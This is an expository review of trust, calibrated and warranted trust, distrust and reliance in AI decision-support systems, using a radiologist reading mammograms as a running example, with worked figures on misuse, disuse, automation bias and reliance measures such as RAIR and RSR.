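# Appropriate trust and maximal trust in AI decision support

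## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An AI decision-support system recommends, predicts or classifies while a person keeps the final decision. Hospitals, banks and schools use such systems. For example, a radiologist might be reading a mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer, on which the software has boxed a patch of tissue and scored it 82 out of 100. The patch looks like ordinary dense tissue to her, and she has perhaps a minute to decide whether to call the patient back for more tests.

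Whether the box helps the radiologist depends on several things that people lump together as "trust" in everyday speech. The software's actual quality on scans like this one is its trustworthiness. The radiologist sees some signs of that quality, and the attitude she forms towards the software from them is her trust. Her reliance is whether she then acts on the box or ignores it. The outcome is a cancer found or missed, or a healthy woman recalled or not. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe most of this chain in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They review a model that psychologists first built for trust between people in organisations, in which actual trustworthiness influences perceived trustworthiness, which leads to trust and then to trusting behaviour. They add that the sequence is "far from a rule".

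### The links of the chain

Trustworthiness is how well a system actually does what people expect of it, for a given task and under given conditions. Software that finds tumours reliably on images from one make of scanner may do badly on images from another, so any claim that it is trustworthy must specify the task and conditions. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, lists reliability, robustness and transparency among the properties that make up trustworthiness. Some psychologists also use the word for the user's impression of the system, which invites confusion because a system can seem more or less trustworthy than it is.

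A radiologist cannot directly observe how trustworthy her software is. She judges it from the box and score it displays, the look of its interface, the vendor's accuracy figure, her colleagues' stories and her own memory of last month's errors. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, sort such information into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, especially its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether the present use is one its designers intended. People also infer one kind from another. A radiologist who has watched the software catch several faint tumours may conclude that it "understands" tissue, though she has observed only its performance. Everett and colleagues point out that people form such impressions quickly and from very little information, so engineers can build a safe and reliable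 system but cannot program anyone's trust in it.

Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed, and much later work adopted this definition. Both conditions matter. A radiologist who already had the biopsy result would not need to trust the software, and if the scan had no consequences, she would risk nothing by following it.

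Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, whereas earlier writers had defined it variously as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky behaviour itself. To organise these definitions, they borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Treating trust as an attitude leaves room for other influences on behaviour, such as workload or the operator's confidence in her own skill. If they had defined trust as behaviour, every click on "accept" would count as trust, and nobody could ask whether trust leads people to accept the right things.

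Some philosophers argue that it is a mistake, and perhaps a harmful one, to talk of trusting software. In their view, genuine trust is a relation between persons and depends on the trusted person's goodwill or sense of commitment. Software has neither, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but cannot genuinely trust it. Everett and colleagues take this objection seriously but answer that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and that this attitude needs studying whether or not it rests on a confusion. Lee and See's definition mostly avoids the objection because it concerns what the user expects and requires no goodwill in the machine, but it leaves open what users mean when they report trust. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the sense that it is honest or well-intentioned, and a person may have one without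 the other.

Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice. If the radiologist recalls the patient because of the box, she has relied on it. Reliance comes in degrees. She might look again at the patch, or raise her own risk estimate partway towards the software's. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as a yes or no is a simplification. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction between trust, which is a subjective perception, and reliance, which is behaviour that a researcher can observe case by case.

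### How adjacent links come apart

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the software performs poorly on the new images. The software is now less trustworthy, but the signs users see haven't changed, because the boxes look as crisp as before and the scores still have two digits. A good system can also seem less trustworthy than it is, for example if it has a clumsy interface and made one memorable error in its first week.

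Two radiologists may also see the same signs and trust a system to different degrees, because people differ in their general disposition to trust, their culture and their experience with other products. Everett and colleagues suggest that people may trust a system partly because its output suits them, so a radiologist with forty scans still to read has some incentive to find an "all clear" convincing.

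Researchers discuss the gap between trust and reliance most. A person may trust a system but not use it. Lee and See note that the operator may have no time to engage the automation, or that engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues add anxiety about new technology and a sense that the stakes are too high. A person may also use a system without trusting it. If the hospital requires a recall for every score above 80, the radiologist has to follow the system whatever she thinks of it. Raees and Papangelis mention this kind of forced reliance. Convenience can have the same effect without a rule. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who think more highly of a human expert's answers but still turn to an AI system because it is always available and they can ask it anonymously.

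*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who measure trust only by questionnaire could wrongly assume that people will, or will not, rely on the system. A high score on a trust scale is evidence about people's attitude, but researchers have to observe people using the system to find out what they do with its advice.

Reliance can lead to a bad outcome, and the most obvious case is when a person follows wrong advice. A person can also reach a good outcome without relying on the advice, when it is right but makes no difference to her decision. If the radiologist had already decided on a recall, her agreement with the software is not evidence that it influenced her. Raees and Papangelis make this point against studies that count agreement as reliance. They also raise the harder case of someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system and gets good results without distinguishing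 good advice from bad in each case. Her results depend wholly on the software, and she has no way to catch its errors when it fails.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong, misuse and disuse, come from aviation and industrial automation. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the machinery's potential benefit.

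According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and designers often contribute to the problem by ignoring the rarity of what the alarm is meant to detect. In an imagined screening programme, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the software flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the 990 healthy women. Only 9 of its 108 flags are correct. A radiologist who sees eleven false flags for every true one will be tempted to dismiss them all, even though the software misses only one cancer in ten. The designers could require stronger evidence before the software flags a woman, which would reduce false flags but miss more cancers. Where to set the threshold depends on the base rate, the share of women screened who have the disease.

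Besides misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Operators are then left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. The term helps correct the impression that misuse and disuse are the user's fault, because Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, judge reliance by what a rational decision maker would do. Relying on an aid is misuse when the person would have done better to ignore it, and ignoring it is disuse when they would have done better to rely on it. By that standard, if software is much less accurate than a radiologist, it is not disuse for her to ignore the boxes it draws. Raees and Papangelis give the definitions now usual in AI research, which judge each case separately.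 Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The two standards can give different results. If the software is right more often than the radiologist, and she can't tell which boxes are wrong, it is rational for her to follow it every time, but the second standard will count the cases where it was wrong as over-reliance.

Misuse often comes from too much trust and disuse from too little, but both can have other causes. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), operators may not notice that they can choose between automated and manual means, or may misjudge what they would gain from each. Dzindolet and colleagues open with a crash in which trust may have played little part. In December 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation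 beacon. The flight computer returned a list of matches, starting with a beacon at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft. The crew picked the first entry out of long habit, and the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and flew into a mountain.

Picking the first entry comes close to what psychologists call automation bias. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut that spares people the work of looking for themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues note that it comes in degrees. At the extreme, a person adopts the system's answer at once. In milder cases, the person gives the answer too much weight, as when the radiologist examines the scan but starts from the box and hardly looks at the other breast. Automation bias is a habit of thought, and misuse is a result of it. The habit does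 no harm when the system happens to be right, which is often, and this is presumably how people acquire it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) discusses it alongside automation complacency, a related problem in which an operator handling several tasks stops monitoring the automated one.

The term "automation bias" has since entered European law. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override the system's output. This requirement to enable awareness of the bias is much weaker than a requirement to eliminate it.

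### What an explanation looks like

So far the radiologist has a box and a number that shows how strongly the software rates the patch as suspicious, but not why. An explanation is information meant to show why a model gave its output, and explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that produces and tests explanations. Users mostly see them in one of three forms.

Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that most influenced the model's output. On a scan, this is usually a heat map with the influential pixels in red. For a loan application, it might be a short list with income and missed payments at the top and a bar showing the influence of each. Similar examples are past cases that the model treats as close to the present one, such as three earlier mammograms with their biopsy results. A written reason is a sentence or two in ordinary language, such as "The patch has an irregular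 edge and contains small calcium deposits."

Heat maps, similar examples and written reasons require different judgments from a radiologist. A heat map shows where the evidence lies, but she must work out what is wrong with the tissue there. With similar examples, she must judge whether the likeness is medically relevant or only a matter of brightness and framing. A written reason is the easiest to understand but can be the hardest to check, because a fluent sentence may fit the image well without describing the computation that produced the score.

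In Lee and See's terms, an explanation gives users information about process, or how the system works. Like other signs of trustworthiness, it can mislead them into trusting the system too much or too little. Everett and colleagues similarly argue that making a system interpretable will not necessarily make people trust it, because trust is something they infer.

### Three aims for designers

The disagreement over what designers should aim for is largely about whether to work on trustworthiness, trust or reliance. One position is that designers should raise trust, because good systems can't help people who refuse to use them. On this view, designers should build and present systems in ways that make people more willing to rely on them.

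A second position is that people's trust in a system should match its trustworthiness. Lee and See designed their account around this aim, and Everett and colleagues endorse it when they warn researchers not to assume that more trust is better.

The third position, which grew out of the debate over explanations, is that researchers should measure usefulness instead of trust. They should test whether people make better decisions with the system or the explanation than without it, and should not aim for a particular level of trust.

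The three would count different things as success in the radiologist's hospital. A designer who wants to raise trust would want her to have more confidence in the software. Someone who wants trust to match trustworthiness would ask whether her confidence dropped when the new scanner arrived and the software got worse. An advocate of usefulness would be satisfied if she missed fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, even if she still complained about the boxes.

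## How appropriate trust is defined

Trust is a state of mind and trustworthiness is a property of the software, so anyone who wants them to match has to decide what counts as a match. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which differ on cases that come up in practice, such as a doctor who trusts a good system for a bad reason.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They plotted trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent trust that falls short of capability, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See called this shortfall "distrust". Many later authors call it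 under-trust, and some of them use "distrust" for a different attitude.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the accuracy of a hospital's software rises over several versions from 60% to 95%, while the radiologists' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises only from 70 to 75. Resolution is low, because trust has risen by only one point for every seven points of accuracy. If a point of trust is comparable to a point of accuracy, the radiologists trusted the first version ten points too much and trust the latest one twenty points too little. If their trust rose evenly with accuracy, the two matched at about 72%. A researcher who tested only that version would have found excellent calibration and missed the low resolution.

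People differ in resolution. Lee and See describe studies in which some operators' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and others' changed rather little. They suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they present this as a possibility for others to investigate. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that they review, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people with a weak tendency caught 18.7%.

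Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Software might be 95% accurate on calcium deposits but only 65% accurate on distorted tissue. If the two are equally common, a radiologist who trusts it at 80 for everything is right on average, but she over-trusts it on distortions and under-trusts it on deposits, by 15 points each. Lee and See would say her trust lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time and circumstances. If the software does worse on images from an old scanner, her trust should drop on days she works with that scanner and recover afterwards.

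High specificity is hard to achieve because it divides a person's experience into small samples. A radiologist may have seen the software read 2,000 scans, but only a dozen of them may have shown distorted tissue on the old scanner, and a dozen cases are weak evidence of how well the software reads such scans.

### Belief equal to trustworthiness

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, tried to organize the existing definitions of appropriate trust. They searched for papers published between 2012 and June 2022 and kept 65 for close study. "Calibrated trust" was the most common term, in 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6, and authors often used such terms interchangeably. About three quarters of the papers the reviewers set out to retrieve offered no definition.

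Definitions of appropriate trust are hard to reconcile. Some require a person's perception of the system's performance to match its actual performance, while others require justified beliefs about the system's dispositions. Another considers only behaviour and defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones, which is the same as the accuracy of their final decisions. By this definition, a user who accepts every prediction without thinking can score higher than one who is more careful. For example, if a model is right in 95 cases out of 100, a user who accepts everything scores 95%, while a user who catches two of the five errors but overrules five correct predictions scores 92%.

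Mehrotra and colleagues put their own definition as an equation. Write *T* for the trustworthiness a person believes the system to have and *TW* for the trustworthiness it actually has. Then:

- trust is appropriate when *T* = *TW*;
- the person over-trusts the system when *T* > *TW*;
- the person under-trusts it when *T* < *TW*.

To relate this to the other terms, they borrowed the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between beliefs, intentions and actions. They place appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust among beliefs. "Well-placed" trust belongs to intentions, and a person has it when what she intends to do is right given how trustworthy the system is. "Justified" trust belongs to actions. A radiologist might correctly believe that her software is poor on images from the new scanner, and intend to read those scans herself before looking at the boxes. If she looks at the boxes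 first anyway at the end of a long shift, her action is wrong even though her belief and intention were right.

Mehrotra and colleagues treat appropriate trust as a kind of belief, which differs slightly from Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. The difference matters when someone knows that a system is 95% accurate but still feels uneasy about it. Her belief satisfies Mehrotra and colleagues' equation, but by Lee and See's definition she may trust the system too little.

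The equation also has no term for time, so it could hold one day and fail the next. Mehrotra and colleagues address this by calling appropriate trust a "maintained state". For them, calibration is the process of correcting over-trust and under-trust through repeated use, and appropriate trust is the result of that process, maintained over many interactions. This excludes someone who only passes through the right level on the way from too much trust to too little. Maintaining appropriate trust is demanding because a system's trustworthiness can change. Their example is an automated vehicle that is highly reliable in dry weather but less reliable in rain, so the driver has to keep adjusting her trust.

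They add that trust may be appropriate without any calibration, which seems to conflict with the idea that appropriate trust is a maintained state. Perhaps the best reading is that a person must stay at the right level of trust but may reach it in any way, including by a lucky first impression.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as trustworthiness. Researchers in 38% of the papers reviewed considered only whether people judged the system's ability correctly. Mehrotra and colleagues want researchers to consider integrity and benevolence too, though they admit that nobody has settled what integrity means in a machine. If trustworthiness has several parts, a single number on each side of the equation can hide mistakes. For example, a loan officer who overestimates a system's accuracy and underestimates its fairness might still arrive at the correct total.

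### Trust in a particular contract

One way around this is to ask what a person trusts a system to do, instead of whether she trusts the system as a whole. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that people trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", meaning any explicit or implicit understanding about what it will do. One contract might be that the system predicts defaults accurately, another that it doesn't discriminate by race, and a third that it keeps applicants' data private. A person trusts the system to keep a contract when she perceives it as able to do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Jacovi and colleagues insist that researchers state the contract, and they suggest the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI as a source of useful ones.

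Jacovi and colleagues use the idea of contracts to answer the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who had argued that trust is never a single state. Hoffman was confident that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally confident that it would crash on long ones. They reply that even if his trust in the program has no single level, his trust in each contract does, and that level can match the program's ability to fulfil the contract.

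Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model under the contract "the model is correct" means trusting that one can see the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They reason from an example similar to this one. Suppose a model gives a yes or no on loan applications and is right half the time, no better than tossing a coin. A loan officer who knows only this seems to have no grounds for trusting it to be correct. An explanation then reveals that the model is right for nine in ten salaried applicants and for only one in ten self-employed applicants, who are equally numerous. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer can now follow it for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest.

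They call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. More exactly, a person's trust in a contract is warranted if someone could, at least in theory, change that trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract. Otherwise, it is unwarranted.

Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways. A user may understand how the system actually reasons and find that it reasons as she thinks it should, much as a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. She needs some idea of what good reasoning looks like, so a layperson could follow every step of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis and still have no grounds for trusting it. Or she may judge the system by its behaviour, as a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Her trust then depends on the quality of the evaluation, and a good record on one hospital's scans may be poor evidence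 of how the system will perform on another's.

### Trust that is right by luck

The causal definition and the equation give different answers when someone arrives at the right level of trust for the wrong reason. Suppose two radiologists use software that is right 90% of the time, and both believe this. One has compared its findings with several hundred biopsy results, while the other trusts it because its interface looks expensive. Both satisfy the equation, but only the first has warranted trust. If an update then cuts the software's accuracy to 70%, the first radiologist will see more errors in her comparisons and lower her estimate. The second sees the same interface and keeps her estimate at 90%, so she now over-trusts the software by 20 percentage points.

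Jacovi and colleagues discuss a case of this kind. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often occur together although neither causes the other. A user who judges the model by its interface will often be right, but her trust is unwarranted even if the model stays good and she never has reason to regret it. They also cite a 2018 study by Ghassemi and others, who found that an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

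Mehrotra and colleagues take the opposite view of such cases. They expect warranted trust to be appropriate most of the time, but they don't think appropriate trust has to be warranted. Their example is a shopper who trusts a website to some degree because of its polished design. This view has some merit, because if good interfaces go with good models, an interface is evidence of the model's quality, and people who are short of time have to use the evidence they can get. But any vendor can break that connection by paying for a better interface without improving the model.

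Trust can also be warranted without satisfying the equation. Suppose a third radiologist follows the software's record closely but always rates it ten points below its accuracy. Her trust is warranted because it rises and falls with the software's quality. Jacovi and colleagues obscure this case by using "calibrated" more or less as a synonym for "warranted". In Lee and See's terms, she has excellent resolution but poor calibration.

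Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in a system, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring their trust again. Researchers might handicap the system, improve its predictions, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. In the hospital where accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and trust from 70 to 75, the test would suggest that the radiologists' trust depended mostly on something other than the software's accuracy.

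A short experiment could make warranted trust look unwarranted. A radiologist might trust her software because of a careful clinical trial. If someone secretly degraded the software this afternoon, her trust wouldn't change by the evening. But if the software had always been worse, its trial results would have been worse and she would have trusted it less, so her trust is warranted by the definition. Researchers who run the test therefore have to give people enough time and evidence to notice the change. Jacovi and colleagues consider methods for testing warrant underdeveloped.

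Jacovi and colleagues could have judged trust by its results instead of its causes. By their account, sociologists consider trust between people justified if the trusted person didn't betray it. But someone able and willing to keep a promise may fail to keep it because of a cold, and it is hard to say whether that person was trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues think machines are easier to judge, because machines have no intentions and their capabilities are well defined. That is optimistic when nobody can establish the right answer to a decision, and both the equation and the causal test need some value for actual trustworthiness.

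### Trust well placed and well refused

If a system can't keep a contract, the right response is to distrust it on that contract. Jacovi and colleagues regard this warranted distrust as a good outcome and as what allows people to use an imperfect system at all. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) builds on their account and sets the goal of avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. It acknowledges that the scheme simplifies how trust works in human societies.

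The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argues that the aim should be to place and refuse trust well, and that more trust is no improvement if it goes to people who don't deserve it. In a passage that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, she says that only people who understand what someone is proposing to them, and are free to accept or refuse it on that basis, can place trust well.

This adds two requirements that the equation lacks, which are that the person can refuse the advice and that she understands what is being proposed. If a hospital makes recall compulsory above a score of 80, a radiologist can't refuse the software's advice, so she is in no position to place her trust well even if she estimates its accuracy perfectly. A patient who accepts AI screening may know the correct accuracy figure from her doctor, but she hasn't understood the proposal if she doesn't know what a false alarm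 would involve.

It is debatable how much understanding O'Neill's condition requires. If it meant knowing how the model works, hardly anyone could place trust well in modern software. Lee and See observed that trust guides people when complexity makes complete understanding impractical, so a strict condition would rule out trust when people most need it. A more plausible condition is that people know what the software is for, how often it fails and what happens to them when it does, which a doctor could explain to a patient in a few minutes.

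### Distrust as a separate attitude

The definitions so far describe distrust either as too little trust or as a belief that a system won't keep a contract. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) consider this incomplete and, following work in organisational psychology, treat trust and distrust as two attitudes that a person can have at the same time.

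The idea goes back to a 1998 paper by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, who argued that trust comes from expecting another party to do beneficial things, and distrust from expecting it to do harmful things. Low trust shows as a lack of hope or confidence, while high distrust shows as vigilance and wariness. Someone who expects both benefit and harm will pursue the opportunities a relationship offers while monitoring its risks.

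Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, apply this to over-reliance. Lowering people's trust so that they accept less bad advice also makes them accept less good advice. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and can't tell which. If she follows nine in ten, she will on average accept 9 wrong recommendations and reject 9 right ones. If her trust falls and she follows only six in ten, she will on average accept 6 wrong recommendations and reject 36 right ones, so she avoids 3 errors but makes 27 new ones.

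The user needs better discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad case by case. Peters and Visser argue that a healthy amount of distrust would encourage this, because a wary person looks for reasons not to accept a particular recommendation while remaining willing to use the system. They also find the usual talk of appropriate trust ambiguous, since saying that trust in an output is inappropriate could mean either that the user should merely lack trust in it or that she should actively suspect it.

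Some of the evidence that trust and distrust are distinct comes from questionnaires. A widely used checklist for measuring trust in automation has 12 items, five of which are about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add everything into a single trust score. Spain and colleagues analysed the answers statistically and found support for two related but separate factors. Studies of online banking and shopping also found that trust and distrust were distinct. In one series of psychological experiments, distrust improved people's memory, and in one of those experiments people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation.

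This evidence is suggestive but thin. People often answer negatively worded questions alike because of the wording, which can produce a second factor even where there is only one attitude. The psychological experiments made people generally suspicious, which doesn't show that suspicion of an AI system improves decisions made with it. Peters and Visser acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what healthy distrust is and what causes it. They also report a complaint from within organisational psychology that work on the two-attitude view has mostly repeated common sense.

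Contracts and specificity may explain more simply some of the observations behind the view that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes. A loan officer who trusts a system on salaried applicants and distrusts it on self-employed ones has both attitudes towards the system, but only one towards each contract. The two-attitude view is needed to describe someone who is both confident and wary about the same contract at once. A good pilot watching an autopilot may well be in this state, but a pilot with a single attitude and a habit of checking would look much the same to an observer.

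Some philosophers define trust in a way that makes it hard to describe someone as both trusting a system highly and distrusting it. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) uses an account called "trust as anti-monitoring", in which trusting something roughly means relying on it without checking up on it. On this account, someone who keeps watching for errors trusts the system less, whereas for Visser and colleagues she may trust it a great deal and also distrust it.

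### Consequences for design

These disagreements lead to different designs. Suppose a hospital finds that its radiologists trust their software at 90 when 75 is warranted. A permanent on-screen notice that the software makes mistakes would satisfy the equation if it lowered average trust to 75. But the notice would be the same whether the software was 60% or 95% accurate, so it would not make trust depend on performance, and the radiologists' trust would be wrong again after the next update.

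A display of the software's recent record against biopsy results would better meet the causal definition, because it would change when the software's performance changed. If it reported results for calcium deposits and distorted tissue separately, it would also support specificity. The hospital would have to decide which contract to report on. A single accuracy figure combines missed cancers with false alarms and doesn't show whether the software works equally well for women of different ages.

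O'Neill's requirements concern the hospital's rules more than its displays. If the radiologists are not allowed to overrule a score above 80, they may learn more from a better display but still can't act on what they learn. To meet the requirements, the hospital would have to let them refuse the advice and accept that they will sometimes be wrong to refuse it.

Designing for healthy distrust means giving people something to check and time to check it. Peters and Visser point out that a tool for spotting errors might leave a trust score unchanged, or even raise it, because people who can verify an output may become more willing to rely on it. A hospital that measured only trust could conclude that the tool had failed or had made the radiologists less careful. Wariness also takes time, and a radiologist with forty scans left to read can't be equally suspicious of every box.

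## How reliance is measured and what misplaced reliance costs

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires measure attitudes, but a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists trust their software appropriately also needs to know what they do with the software's advice and how many mistakes they make as a result.

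### What a trust score leaves open

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item checklist that researchers still use more than any other trust questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues tested this checklist, which Spain and colleagues had analysed earlier. Each of 1,485 participants watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and filled in the checklist after each. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

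The checklist clearly separated the good systems from the bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the gap for the cars was similar. There was less support for the usual single score, which averages the trust items with the reversed distrust items. As in Spain and colleagues' analysis, a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single-factor model, though it still missed one of the usual thresholds for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against a single overall score, but they accept that the wording of the items could also explain the result.

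People with very different attitudes can get similar results when trust and distrust are combined into a single score. Suppose one radiologist uses her software a great deal, checks it constantly, and rates both her trust and her distrust at 6 out of 7. Another is new to the software, has no opinion of it, and rates both at 2. Their overall scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle of the scale.

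Even separate scores for trust and distrust can't show whether trust is appropriate, because nobody knows what trust score a given level of accuracy warrants. The chatbot that answered every question correctly scored 4.57 out of 7 for trust, which may be too little for a flawless system or may be sensible caution after a single video.

Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing systems. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust. Most commonly, researchers gave people a more reliable and a less reliable system and checked whether they trusted the more reliable one more. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this measure is relative. If people rate their trust at 80 out of 100 for a system that is right 60% of the time, and at 95 for one that is right 90% of the time,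 they have ranked the systems correctly but may still trust both too much. Some researchers instead calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, but ratings that are always too high can still correlate perfectly with reliability.

Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. In one experiment by Jensen and others, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images participants should delegate. Delegating 18 might count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This method gives a fixed standard, but it measures reliance rather than trust, since a participant who delegated 18 images may have trusted the aid too much or may have wanted less work.

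People's ratings of an AI system partly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in a system and more intention to rely on it also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to rate the system lower, while those who made more use of its explanations tended to rate it higher. A hospital that judged its software by ratings alone might therefore favour a change that led its radiologists to look at the scans less.

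### Agreement and switching

Behavioural measures are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system read the same 100 scans, and each answers either "recall" or "all clear". Both are right in 55 cases, only the system is right in 25, only the radiologist is right in 15, and neither is right in 5. Alone, the radiologist gets 70 right and the system gets 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 40 cases. Assume she always keeps her answer when the system agrees with it, so the system can change her answer only in those 40 cases.

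The system also displays its confidence. It is right in 18 of the 20 disagreements where its confidence is high, and in only 7 of the 20 where its confidence is low. The radiologist follows it when its confidence is high and keeps her own answer when it is low, so she gets 18 of the first group and 13 of the second right. With the 55 cases where both were already right, her total is 86.

A colleague with the same skill ignores the confidence display and tosses a coin whenever he and the system disagree. On average, he follows the system in half of the 25 cases where it is right and keeps his own answer in half of the 15 where he is right. He therefore gets an average of 20 of the disagreements right, and 75 cases in total.

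These radiologists score the same on two of the simplest measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Both radiologists have an agreement fraction of 80% and a switch fraction of 50%. The agreement fraction is also hard to interpret because it includes cases in which the advice made no difference. Even if the hospital turned the software off, each radiologist's answers would match the software's in 60 cases out of 100.

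He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also measure accuracy in cases of initial disagreement. This does distinguish the two radiologists, since she gets 77.5% of those cases right and he gets 50%. But the figure doesn't show whether a person's remaining errors come from following bad advice or ignoring good advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that keep those errors apart. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The researchers look only at cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start:

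- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

The rate of under-reliance is one minus RAIR, and the rate of over-reliance is one minus RSR. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because initial agreement is not evidence of reliance. They add that it matters ethically whether the advice led a person to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

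The radiologist who uses the confidence display switches in 18 of the 25 cases where only the system was right, so her RAIR is 72%. She keeps her answer in 13 of the 15 cases where only she was right, so her RSR is 87%. Her coin-tossing colleague scores 50% on both. Someone who always follows the system has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse.

A person who follows the system in a randomly chosen share of disagreements will have a RAIR equal to that share and an RSR equal to the remainder, so the two will add up to 100%. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad will have a higher sum, as the radiologist does at 159%.

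In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a system that was right on exactly half of the selected reviews. Among participants who received advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the system's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, almost as if they had switched at random. The high RSR mostly reflects their reluctance to change their minds.

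Other participants saw the advice with the influential words highlighted. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR was 69.5%, which add up to 108%, so they were slightly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The rise in RAIR only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in RSR could easily have been due to chance.

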